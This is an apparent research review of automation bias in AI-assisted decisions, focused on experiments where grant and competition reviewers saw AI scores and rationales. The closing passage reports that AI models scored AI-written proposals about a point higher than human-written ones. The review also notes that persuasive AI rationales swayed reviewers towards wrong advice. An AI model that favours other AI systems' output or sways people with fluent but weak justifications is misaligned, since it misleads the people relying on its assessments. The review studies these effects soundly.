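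Evidence is mixed on whether accountability reduces automation bias. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites a flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this association in an analysis they ran afterwards, and it may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. Telling the pilots they were accountable may have had little effect because they already felt that way.

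### How far expertise protects professionals

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten ratings correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

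When the supposed AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

These falls compare the radiologists' performance after wrong advice with their performance after right advice, so they combine the harm of wrong advice with any benefit of right advice. They don't show how well the radiologists would have done without advice. They also don't show whether the radiologists stopped examining the scans or examined them carefully but anchored on the suggested rating.

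Work closer to ordinary practice has produced milder results. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. People in experiments also notice some of a machine's mistakes. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an aid's recommended manoeuvre in 75.3% of the trials where it was right and 56.6% of those where it was wrong.

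### Officials who overrode wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a case where checking worked better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score before deciding whether the county should investigate. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score. The researchers worked out what the scores should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

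The call screeners had their own evidence, since they had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records. They also took some account of the software, because their decisions changed after the county introduced it. But nobody assigned the faulty scores at random, and a screener who relied mainly on her own judgment would often have overridden a wrong score without realising it was wrong. That might be good enough for an applicant, because a reviewer who forms a view from the application itself can resist a bad AI score without spotting the model's mistake.

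However, overriding can be selective. In three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow it when it supposedly came from the algorithm. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched group stereotypes, whether it was attributed to an algorithm or a human. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

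Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find the same pattern in their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had policed childcare benefits using an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias, but the experiment can't confirm this.

Selective adherence could be hard to see in a funder's records. Reviewers might open the annex when the AI gives a famous laboratory a low score, but accept the same score for an unknown engineer. The funder would see many overrides and might conclude that its reviewers were checking the AI's work. It would have to compare override rates across groups of applicants to find the problem.

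### What changes with language models

A gauge alarm or a mammogram rating comes with little explanation, whereas a language model can give several paragraphs of plausible reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

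About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so if the errors had no effect on the other cases, the loss on the affected ones would have been about 28 points. The training didn't make the physicians immune to flawed advice. It may have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did, because every participant had taken the course.

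Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Two thirds of the participants could ask an AI assistant, which gave the correct answer on some puzzles and the obvious wrong one on others, always with a short explanation. These participants consulted the assistant on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

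The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have made the same mistake alone. People without the assistant answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. With the assistant available, accuracy was 71.0% on puzzles where it was right and 31.5% where it was wrong. The assistant's wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points. If they affected only the people who asked for help, they lowered those people's accuracy by about 27 points.

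Shaw and Nave also recorded participants' answers, not how carefully they checked the advice. Some participants may have read the incorrect explanation closely and found it convincing, rather than failing to read it. A funder would need different remedies for these two failures, since more reading time won't necessarily help a reviewer who finds a bad argument persuasive.

In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those with no limit. Time pressure made people less accurate overall, but no more likely to follow bad advice once they had asked for it. In the prescribing study, interruptions and complexity did not increase automation bias either.

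In a third experiment, people earned money for correct answers and were told after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group, and they also followed more of the correct advice. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback. Even with both, people who regularly used the assistant solved only 41% of the puzzles on which its advice was wrong.

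In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a test of reasoning ability followed fewer. People who enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call having a high need for cognition, were more accurate on the puzzles where the assistant was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found that an AI more easily persuaded people low in this trait.

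*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. Access to the AI raised their average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. This could matter in a panel, because when a reviewer says that part of an application is outside her field, a colleague may look at it more closely. That extra check probably won't happen if the AI's rationale has made her feel competent to judge that part herself.

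Adding reasons to a recommendation can make people follow bad advice more often. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 lay people to approve or reject loan applications with help from an AI that was wrong on 4 of 12. Some participants also saw the AI's prediction of how much money they would gain or lose with each choice. They followed the AI more often than those who saw only its recommendation, especially when it was wrong. This was a small pilot that did not require lending experience, but its task is one of the closest to judging grant applications among the studies covered here.

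Professionals can also underuse a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Giving experts access to good advice doesn't mean they will use it, and a funder that worried only about over-reliance would miss this.

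### Which conditions apply to grant reviewers

Grant reviewers have good reasons to skip checks. They review alongside their own research, applications are long, and when a model is usually right they have little reason to open an annex. Like the physicians in Pakistan, they are experts, but their expertise varies within a single application. A reviewer who designs sensors may know little about how water companies buy equipment, so on that part of the leak sensor application she would be closer to the inexperienced radiologists.

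Reviewers also lack the feedback that people received in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, so they are unlikely to see the AI fail and start checking its advice again. A funder could not easily pay them for accuracy either, because it rarely learns which scores were right.

The cockpit experiments carry over less well to the AI score itself. The students could compare every instruction with a gauge they knew to be correct. A reviewer can similarly check the annex to see whether the engineer ran field trials, but nothing in the application settles whether it deserves a 3 or a 6. Automation bias is therefore most likely to affect what reviewers believe an application contains. A reviewer who already has an opinion of the project's merit is more likely to move part of the way towards the AI score, as Reviewer A did.

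The experiments also included many wrong suggestions. The radiologists saw them on 30% of the later mammograms, and the physicians in the group given flawed advice saw them on half of their cases. A funder's model might make serious mistakes much less often, which would do less total damage. But reviewers would then have fewer chances to become suspicious and might miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

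Reviewers usually have more time than the people in these experiments. They also have to write comments, which should make them engage with the application unless they just rephrase the AI's rationale. Several people normally read each application, which should help if they read it independently. But if all three reviewers of the leak sensor application start from the same rationale, they may all miss the engineer's double-counted salary.

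## Two experiments that showed AI recommendations to funding reviewers

Two experiments have tested how AI advice affects people judging funding applications. Most people in the other experiments on automation bias were flying simulators, reading scans or solving puzzles. At MIT Solve, an American competition for social innovators, screeners saw an AI recommendation before they passed or failed applications. At CDTI, Spain's national innovation agency, reviewers scored each application before they saw the AI's assessment. The advice changed many of the MIT Solve screeners' decisions, while the CDTI reviewers kept about four in five of their original scores.

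### The MIT Solve experiment

MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for technology that addresses social problems. Winners get $10,000, coaching and access to further funding. More than 2,200 teams applied in 2024. The first stage, screening, normally removes about half the applications, and the rest go to outside judges. Two screeners read each application separately and meet only if they disagree.

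A screener asks five questions in order and fails the application at the first "no". Is the application complete, appropriate and intelligible? Has the project reached at least the prototype stage? Does it address the competition's theme? Does it rely on technology? Is the application good enough to justify an outside reviewer's time? MIT Solve's staff and regular screeners consider the first and last questions subjective and the middle three objective.

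Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, randomly selected 48 of the 531 applications to a 2024 health equity competition and had OpenAI's GPT-4 screen them. They prompted the model separately for each question and gave it examples of passes and failures from the previous year. Each time, the model wrote a rationale of about 200 words and gave a percentage for how likely the application was to pass. The researchers counted anything below 75% as a fail. They chose this threshold because MIT Solve wanted to remove more than half of the applications, and they admit that it is somewhat arbitrary. The model passed 20 of the 48.

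The 228 screeners included 72 experts, of whom 20 were MIT Solve staff and 52 were its judges and affiliates. The other 156, whom the researchers call community screeners, were 113 business undergraduates in Seattle and 43 members of a leadership programme for students from low-income families. Each person worked under two of three conditions, in random order. In one condition they saw no recommendation, in another the model's pass or fail on each question, and in the third its rationales as well. They had a timed two and a half minutes per application. Screeners in all three conditions could open an AI-written summary of the application, so no condition was entirely free of AI.

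| | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners passed the application | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Screeners agreed with the model | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when the model passed it | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when the model failed it | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

Screeners in the first column did not see the model's advice, so their 54% shows how often they agreed with the model without it. Seeing the advice raised agreement by about 20 percentage points. It also made screeners stricter, because the model was stricter than they were. The model was stricter partly because of its 75% threshold. With a lower threshold, it might have passed more applications than the screeners did, and their readiness to follow it could have raised the pass rate.

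### Where the rationale made a difference

When the model recommended passing an application, screeners were 10.4 percentage points more likely to pass it, whether or not they saw the model's rationale. The rationale also made no detectable difference when the model failed an application on an objective question. Among screeners without advice, 41% passed such an application. The recommendation alone lowered that figure by 22.9 points and the recommendation with a rationale lowered it by 19.6, a gap well within chance.

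The results differed for applications that the model failed on subjective grounds. Without advice, 76% of screeners passed these applications. The recommendation alone lowered the pass rate by 20.3 percentage points, and a recommendation with a rationale lowered it by 31.8 points (p = 0.006 for the difference between the two reductions).

On objective questions, the bare recommendation eliminated more than half of the passes that the model recommended against. On subjective questions, it eliminated about a quarter, and adding the rationale raised this to 42%. A screener with little time may accept the model's finding that a project has no prototype, but a bare "fail" gives her little reason to abandon her own opinion of the project's quality, whereas two hundred words of criticism might. The objective result is less certain, because when the researchers compared each screener only with herself,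 the effect of the bare recommendation fell to 10.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The subjective results barely changed.

The rationale had its strongest effect on judgments that screeners could not check. If a model failed the leak sensor for having no prototype, a screener could look for one in the application, but nothing there would disprove a claim that the sensor lacked promise.

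Having two screeners read each application offers less protection when both see the same advice. Suppose that the two decide separately, and that every application the model fails on subjective grounds is equally likely to be failed by a screener. Both would then fail such an application about 6% of the time without advice, 19% with a recommendation and 31% with a rationale. MIT Solve's screeners meet only when they disagree, so nobody would discuss the applications that both fail.

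Experts and community screeners responded similarly to the advice, except that rationales for passing an application seemed to sway mainly the non-experts. In the Foster School of Business interview *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux said that experts examined the model's suggestions more critically and seemed to look for proof, but ended up agreeing most of the time. He added that the AI did not speed up the work, though the experiment was unlikely to show much time saved because everyone had the same short time limit.

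Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks for everyone except the MIT Solve staff. When the model failed an application on objective grounds and gave a rationale, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, compared with the pattern among screeners without advice. When the model failed an application on subjective grounds without a rationale, screeners who clicked more were more likely to fail it too. The researchers suggest that these screeners were searching the application for the model's reason, and that being given a rationale made the search seem unnecessary.

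This is plausible, but the clicks are weak evidence for it. The experiment did not randomize how much screeners clicked, so a screener who already disagreed with the model may have clicked more to find support for her view.

### Whether the advice improved the selection

The researchers used outside judges' ratings of the applications as a stand-in for the right answer. In their 2024 working paper, screeners who saw only recommendations selected better applications than either of the other groups. The paper has since gone through several versions. Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) presented a short version at an information systems conference, and Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) presented a full one at the same conference a year later. The full version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, covers 3,002 decisions. In it, screeners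 in both AI conditions outperformed those without advice, with no further gain from the rationale.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which recommendations alone improve the quality of decisions and rationales do not. In every version that reports results on quality, adding a rationale brought no improvement over the recommendation alone. The versions differ on whether screeners who saw rationales did better than screeners who had no advice.

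The rationales seem to have done the most harm when the model was wrong. It recommended rejecting some applications that the judges rated highly. Ayoubi said in an interview for ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that screeners who saw only the recommendation overrode about 80% of these mistaken rejections, while those who also saw the rationale overrode 40%.

The drop from 80% to 40% understates the problem, because screeners who saw the rationale had almost stopped distinguishing between the model's good rejections and its bad ones. They overrode about 35% of all rejections and 40% of the mistaken ones. Screeners who saw only the recommendation overrode about 40% of all rejections and 80% of the mistaken ones.

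That calculation combines a figure from a podcast with figures from an earlier paper. It depends on few applications, because the model failed only 28 and the judges can have rated only some of those highly. The judges' ratings are also opinions and have the same reliability problems as any other review. But the newer version that Wright quotes reports the same pattern, with more false rejections (applications screened out that the judges would have advanced) and fewer "productive overrides". According to the 2025 version, unconventional projects may be especially exposed.

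GPT-4 was several generations old by late 2026. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would also justify them more persuasively. We can't tell from the MIT Solve results which change would matter more.

### The Neotec experiment

CDTI ran its test in Neotec, a programme that funds young technology companies. According to the *Neotec Shadow Experiment* project page from Innovation Growth Lab, CDTI's research partner, the test ran alongside the official process and could not affect who received money. Reviewers scored one aspect of each application, its likely social impact, from 0 to 10.

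According to CDTI's *Shadow Experiment Neotec* (2026), 116 people made 828 evaluations of 348 proposals. Thirty were outside experts in social impact, 34 were CDTI staff with experience of assessing Neotec applications, and 52 were CDTI staff who volunteered but do not normally work on Neotec. Each person scored a proposal, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their score.

Two models produced that assessment. The first estimated social impact from anonymised parts of the company's business plan. The second, built on Google's Gemini, received the proposal and this estimate, and was instructed to take the estimate as valid, find relevant evidence in the proposal and write a coherent justification. Reviewers were randomly assigned either a neutral text that summarised the evidence or a persuasive one that presented the same evidence with value judgments.

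Outside experts changed their scores in 23% of evaluations, the volunteers in 24% and the Neotec staff in 8%. Eighty per cent of the outside experts and 65% of the volunteers changed at least one score, so most people in these two groups took the AI's advice occasionally. Three quarters of the Neotec staff never changed a score.

About 90% of the changes went in the AI's direction. If reviewers had changed their scores only because they took a second look, more of the changes would probably have gone the other way. Reviewers were also more likely to revise when the AI's score was far from their own, changing 25% of their scores when the gap was larger than average and 14% when it was smaller.

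Persuasive wording raised the share of changed scores from 14% to 24%. Most of this increase came from the outside experts, whom CDTI had recruited for their knowledge of social impact. They changed 12% of their scores after reading neutral text and 33% after reading persuasive text. The volunteers' rate rose from 22% to 26%, and the Neotec staff's from 8% to 9%. Both texts presented the same evidence for the same score, so the persuasive text's value judgments were enough to nearly triple the outside experts' rate.

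The wording mattered most when the AI recommended a higher score. Neutral text then raised scores by an average of 0.05 points, while persuasive text raised them by 0.4. When the AI recommended a lower score, neutral text lowered scores by an average of 0.3 points and persuasive text by 0.4. Reviewers who read the neutral text lowered their scores more than they raised them, much like the grant reviewers who saw invented scores, and the persuasive text removed this difference. At MIT Solve, by contrast, a rationale did not make screeners more likely to follow a recommendation to pass. They already passed 78% of the applications the model recommended passing, which left less room for a rationale to raise the figure.

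### Whether Neotec's reviewers followed good advice

For 279 applications approved between 2021 and 2023, CDTI had surveys in which the companies reported their social impact at the end of the project. It used these to check whether the AI's score or the reviewer's was closer to the reported impact. Reviewers changed 25% of their scores when the AI's was closer and 16% when it was further away. CDTI concludes that reviewers did not follow the AI blindly and were sensitive to the quality of its advice.

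The size of the disagreement may explain part of this difference. A reviewer's extreme score is often further from the outcome than a model's moderate score, and it also makes the gap between the two larger. Since reviewers revised more often when the gap was large, they could have followed better advice more often without recognising that it was better.

The persuasive text weakened any tendency reviewers had to follow better advice more than worse advice. When the AI was closer to the outcome, reviewers moved towards its advice by an average of 0.33 points after neutral text and 0.54 after persuasive text. When it was further away, they moved by 0.12 and 0.28. Persuasion therefore increased the useful movement by about two thirds and more than doubled the harmful movement. With neutral text, the movement towards worse advice was too small to distinguish from zero.

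CDTI also measured how well the scores predicted the projects' outcomes. It ranked the projects by score and by reported impact, calculated the average difference between each project's two positions, and converted the result to a scale from 0 (one ranking is the reverse of the other) to 100 (the rankings match exactly). On this scale, the accuracy of reviewers' scores rose from about 38 before they saw the AI's assessment to about 42 afterwards.

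CDTI's chart labels 0 as "no predictive capacity", but a ranking drawn at random would do much better than 0. With n projects, a random ranking puts each one about n/3 places from its true position on average, and a fully reversed ranking puts it about n/2 places away. The random ranking therefore scores

100 × (1 − (n/3) ÷ (n/2)) ≈ 33

Compared with chance, unaided reviewers were only about 5 points better, and reviewers who had seen the AI's assessment were about 9 points better. The gain of about 4 points is small on a scale with 67 points between chance and perfection, but it is nearly as large as the unaided reviewers' advantage over chance.

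The companies' surveys are a poor measure of social impact because the companies assessed themselves and the questions did not match the criterion that reviewers applied. The AI also had an advantage because it used the same surveys as its reference for social impact. It may have learned what companies tend to report, which would improve its score on this test without making it better at judging social impact. Every company in the comparison had won a grant, so rejected applications are missing here too.

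### Why the screeners moved more

The results of the two experiments differ partly because of how changes were counted. CDTI's figure of about 20% covers all evaluations, including those where the reviewer and the AI nearly agreed and there was little to change. At MIT Solve, the advice eliminated between a quarter and a little over half of the passes that went against the model's recommendation. The nearest Neotec equivalent is the 25% of scores that changed when the gap between reviewer and AI was larger than average. The advice still had more effect on MIT Solve's screeners, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

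Pass or fail decisions also exaggerate the influence of advice on applications near the threshold and hide it on others. Suppose a screener privately rates an application 5.2 out of 10 and passes anything above 5. If advice lowers her rating by 0.3, her pass becomes a fail, and the records show a complete reversal. On Neotec's scale, the same shift would appear as a small change, or not at all if she rounded her score. If she had rated the application 8, she would still pass it, and the records would show no influence.

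The experiments also differed in when reviewers saw the AI's assessment. Neotec's reviewers had already read the proposal and committed to a score, so to follow the AI they had to overturn their own judgment. MIT Solve's screeners could adopt the recommendation without forming a judgment, as Reviewer B did with the leak sensor. In interviews afterwards, several screeners suggested that people should form an opinion before seeing the AI's.

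Scoring first cannot explain all of the Spanish reviewers' reluctance to revise their scores. The medical school reviewers who saw invented scores had also scored first, yet they revised about twice as often as Neotec's outside experts, perhaps because they saw actual numbers that seemed to come from colleagues. CDTI describes the AI's contribution as a text and calls the score behind it "underlying". If reviewers had to infer that score from a neutral summary of evidence, some may not have realised that it differed from theirs.

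The timer at MIT Solve must have made checking difficult. If the rationales for the five questions were about 200 words each, reading all 1,000 words would take around four minutes at a normal pace. Screeners had two and a half minutes for the rationales and the application together. They can't have weighed all the model's arguments against the evidence, and many probably skimmed a few sentences and judged how convincing they sounded. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a time limit did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice, but both the puzzles and the explanations that came with the advice were short.

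The experiments seem to contradict each other on whether experience makes reviewers harder to influence. Neotec's own assessors changed a third as many scores as the outsiders, while MIT Solve's experts were about as easy to influence as undergraduates. But MIT Solve counted anyone affiliated with the organisation as an expert. Most of these experts were judges and affiliates rather than the staff who screen applications, and all of them worked under time pressure. Neotec's assessors were doing a familiar task in their own programme. They also differed from the other two groups in more than experience, because they mainly reviewed proposals from 2025 while the others reviewed older ones.

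It is also unclear whether the assessors were right to resist the AI's advice, because only 31 of their evaluations concerned projects with known outcomes, which is too few to judge. CDTI suspects that they relied on the AI somewhat too little. It describes an institution with little tolerance for uncertainty, where correcting a score can feel risky and leaving it alone is safe. The assessors also had little to gain from changing their minds, since the experiment did not affect real grants.

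Neither experiment varied the order, the time limit or the type of decision, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A funder could test the effect of the order fairly cheaply by showing the same AI assessments to half of its reviewers before they score and to the other half afterwards.

### Why a rationale is weak extra evidence

A reviewer who sees a low score and then a page of reasons for it may feel that she has two pieces of evidence. Usually she has little more than one. Once she knows the score, the rationale should change her mind only to the extent that the model would have written something different about a better application:

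odds that the application is weak, after the rationale = odds after the score alone × (chance of this rationale if it is weak ÷ chance of this rationale if it is strong)

Suppose a reviewer who has seen an AI score of 3 thinks the application is as likely to be weak as strong. Suppose also that the model writes a convincing list of weaknesses for 95% of the weak applications it scores 3, and for 90% of the strong ones it wrongly scores 3. The ratio of these rates is 1.06, so a convincing list raises the probability that the application is weak from 50% to 51%. A fluent model can find something to criticise in almost any application, so a convincing list is almost no evidence that the application is weak.

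Confirming a fact, however, does give the reviewer new information. If 60% of such weak applications lack field data and only 10% of the strong ones do, confirming that the data are missing raises the probability that the application is weak from 50% to 86%. With the leak sensor, checking the rationale would have given the reviewer evidence against the score, because the annex contains a year of field trials. In both cases, the information comes from the application, and the reviewer uses the rationale only to know where to look.

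In Neotec's set-up, the text model was instructed to treat the score as valid, so it would have produced an equally thorough case for a 3 or a 7. Its text could still draw attention to evidence that a reviewer had missed, but its agreement with the first model did not confirm the score.

MIT Solve's model, GPT-4, worked in the other order, writing its reasons before its percentage, so the reasons could influence the verdict. Lane and colleagues still warn against reading them as a record of how the model reached its decision. They also note that the same prompt can produce a different assessment, with different reasons, on another run. Screeners saw only one run, so they could not tell whether another would have produced the opposite assessment.

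A model that receives a score may adapt its review to match, even without instructions to justify the score. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, asked three models to review 98 published papers in the health professions and rate them from 1 to 4, as British universities do when they prepare for national research assessments. Specialists had already rated the papers. When the researchers gave the models the specialists' score, the models' own scores became more accurate in every configuration. The largest model matched the specialists on 84% of papers, up from 64%.

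When the researchers supplied each score from 1 to 4 in turn, the models' final score matched the supplied one only 32% of the time. A model that ignored the hint and always gave a paper the same rating would have matched it 25% of the time, so the effect was modest. But changing only the supplied score could change the written review of the same paper. When the correct score raised a rating that had been too low, the review tended to have more sentences about strengths and fewer about weaknesses. When it lowered a rating that had been too high, the review usually contained less about novelty.

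Preiss and Yang also found that the models were much better at reproducing the specialists' praise than their criticism. The reviews covered about 76% of the strengths the specialists listed when the hint had corrected a rating that was too low, but only about 24% of the weaknesses when it had corrected one that was too high. Another model did the counting, and the reviewing models were well behind those available in late 2026, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models. If the pattern does, an AI could correctly give an application a low score but list the wrong faults, which reviewers might then pass on to the applicant as feedback.

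Experiments in other fields give little reason to expect that explanations alone improve decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model made people somewhat more likely to rely on an AI's predictions but no more accurate, however persuasive the writing was. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over no explanation. The students were novices, but DHInsights (2026) describes research on skin lesions in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good among both lay people and primary care physicians.

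Explanations can help when they make the advice easier to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* discusses an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI's answer about a text by reading the text or working through the AI's explanation. Both took about the same effort, and people tended to accept the answer without doing either. The researcher Helena Vasconcelos argues that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task.

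By that standard, a thousand-word argument about whether a project has promise is a poor explanation, since a reviewer could read much of the application in the same time. An example of a good explanation is "The budget counts one engineer's salary twice, on pages 14 and 17", because a reviewer can check in a minute whether it is true.

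## When following the AI score improves or worsens the funding list

A reviewer who moves her score towards an AI score improves the funding list only if the AI score adds accurate information she lacked. Even an AI score that would help one reviewer can harm a panel of five, because all five take on the same error.

### How accurate AI scores are

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six models score 2,267 applications from 2023, submitted to two British research councils, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and the physical sciences. The best model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which scored each application ten times under varied prompts. The average of those ten scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and 0.17 with the panel members', where 1 means the same order and 0 means no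 relationship.

Human reviewers did not agree much either. Two reviewers' scores had an average correlation of 0.24, and the model's correlation with a single reviewer was 0.19, so on this measure the model did slightly worse than a human reviewer. The gap was larger for panel members, whose scores had a correlation of 0.38 with one another and 0.14 with the model's. But panel members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably explains some of their agreement. They also scored only the shortlisted applications, where differences in quality were smaller and harder to detect.

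If the reviewers' averages were correct, someone choosing between two applications by the model's score would pick the better one 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The model's scores also varied less than the reviewers'. In one competition, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while the model's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. A reviewer who sees an AI score of 4.7 might read it as a high score, but it is about average for the model. Thelwall and colleagues therefore treat the ranking as the useful output.

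These results may understate what AI can do. The funder required the researchers to work in a secure environment without internet access, so they used small and medium-sized open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models also saw only two sections of each application.

Giving an AI model more of an application to read doesn't always improve its scores. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* tested a Gemma model on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' scores when it read only titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it read the full text. The sample was small, but a model that does better with less text may be recognizing topics and methods that reviewers tend to like, rather than judging whether the plan would work.

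### Tests of stronger models

In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) used a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge proposals for experiments on three neutron-beam instruments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The model compared every pair of proposals in a funding round rather than scoring each one, and the researchers calculated a ranking from the wins and losses. The correlation with the human ranking was typically around 0.6, but ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 across rounds.

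That is much higher than in the British test, but not all of the difference is due to the model. Comparing pairs may work better than scoring, and proposals for one instrument are easier to compare than proposals from a whole discipline. The researchers also broke ties in the human ranking with the model's ranking, which pushes the correlation up.

Ding and colleagues then checked both rankings against the papers that accepted proposals eventually produced. On their measure, a random ranking would average 0.5. The model scored 0.48 and the reviewers 0.47 for one instrument, and the model scored 0.54 and the reviewers 0.51 for another. Neither did clearly better than chance at spotting productive proposals, though the researchers correctly conclude that the model did no worse than people.

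The most favourable result from a funder comes from Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*. This funder at Stanford University built a system of AI agents that analysed each proposal and then made more than a thousand head-to-head comparisons. In a test on over 200 past applications from four years, the AI ranking was as good as the generalist reviewers' at identifying the proposals that the organisation had eventually funded, although it would have shortlisted slightly different ones.

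The generalists had an advantage in this test because their own rankings had helped decide which proposals reached the final stage, so it is impressive that the AI matched them. But one weakness of tests on past decisions is that funded projects often leave traces online, which agents that search the literature can find unless someone prevents it. Stanford Impact Labs also acknowledges that there is no objective benchmark for the right shortlist.

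Other favourable results are harder to interpret. *AstroReview* (2025) reports that an AI agent identified accepted telescope proposals with 87% accuracy, but an agent that approved nearly everything would also identify most of the accepted ones. *FundingClaw* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and experienced Chinese grant reviewers gave similar average scores on most criteria, but all the proposals in that comparison came from AI systems.

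An AI can match human scores on average and still rank proposals differently. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had people and several models judge 70 one-page research proposals from student teams. GPT-4.1 came closest to the level of the human scores, yet it often disagreed with people about which proposal was better. A funder with a fixed budget needs the ranking to be right. Stronger models probably rank applications better than Gemma did, but none of these tests used a large, mixed set of ordinary grant applications.

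### Errors that AI reviewers share

A funder might hope to cancel out one model's errors by averaging several models, just as it averages several reviewers. If m models have the same error variance v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, then

error variance of their average = v × (c + (1 − c) ÷ m)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three models' scores would cut the error variance by a third, and adding more models could never cut it by more than half. Averaging repeated runs of one model reduces only the errors that change from run to run.

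AI reviewers do seem to have a lot in common. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) generated AI reviews of 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with the human scores, so most of what the AI scores had in common did not reflect what the human reviewers valued.

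The models' reviews were often generic, so their agreement may not reflect real merits that people missed. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of about 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

Baumann and colleagues also looked at 8,015 papers that had received both human and AI-generated reviews at the conference. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper would have the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score about 71% of the time. This comparison is circular in the same way as the Stanford test, because the decision-makers had access to the reviews and may have trusted the human ones more.

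Some of the shared errors favour particular applicants. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared four one-page proposals for each of eight research projects, one written by a human researcher and three by AI models. Four human reviewers, who did not know who had written what, gave the human-written and AI-written proposals the same average score of about 3.5 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 also gave the human-written proposals about 3.5 but scored the AI-written ones about a point higher.

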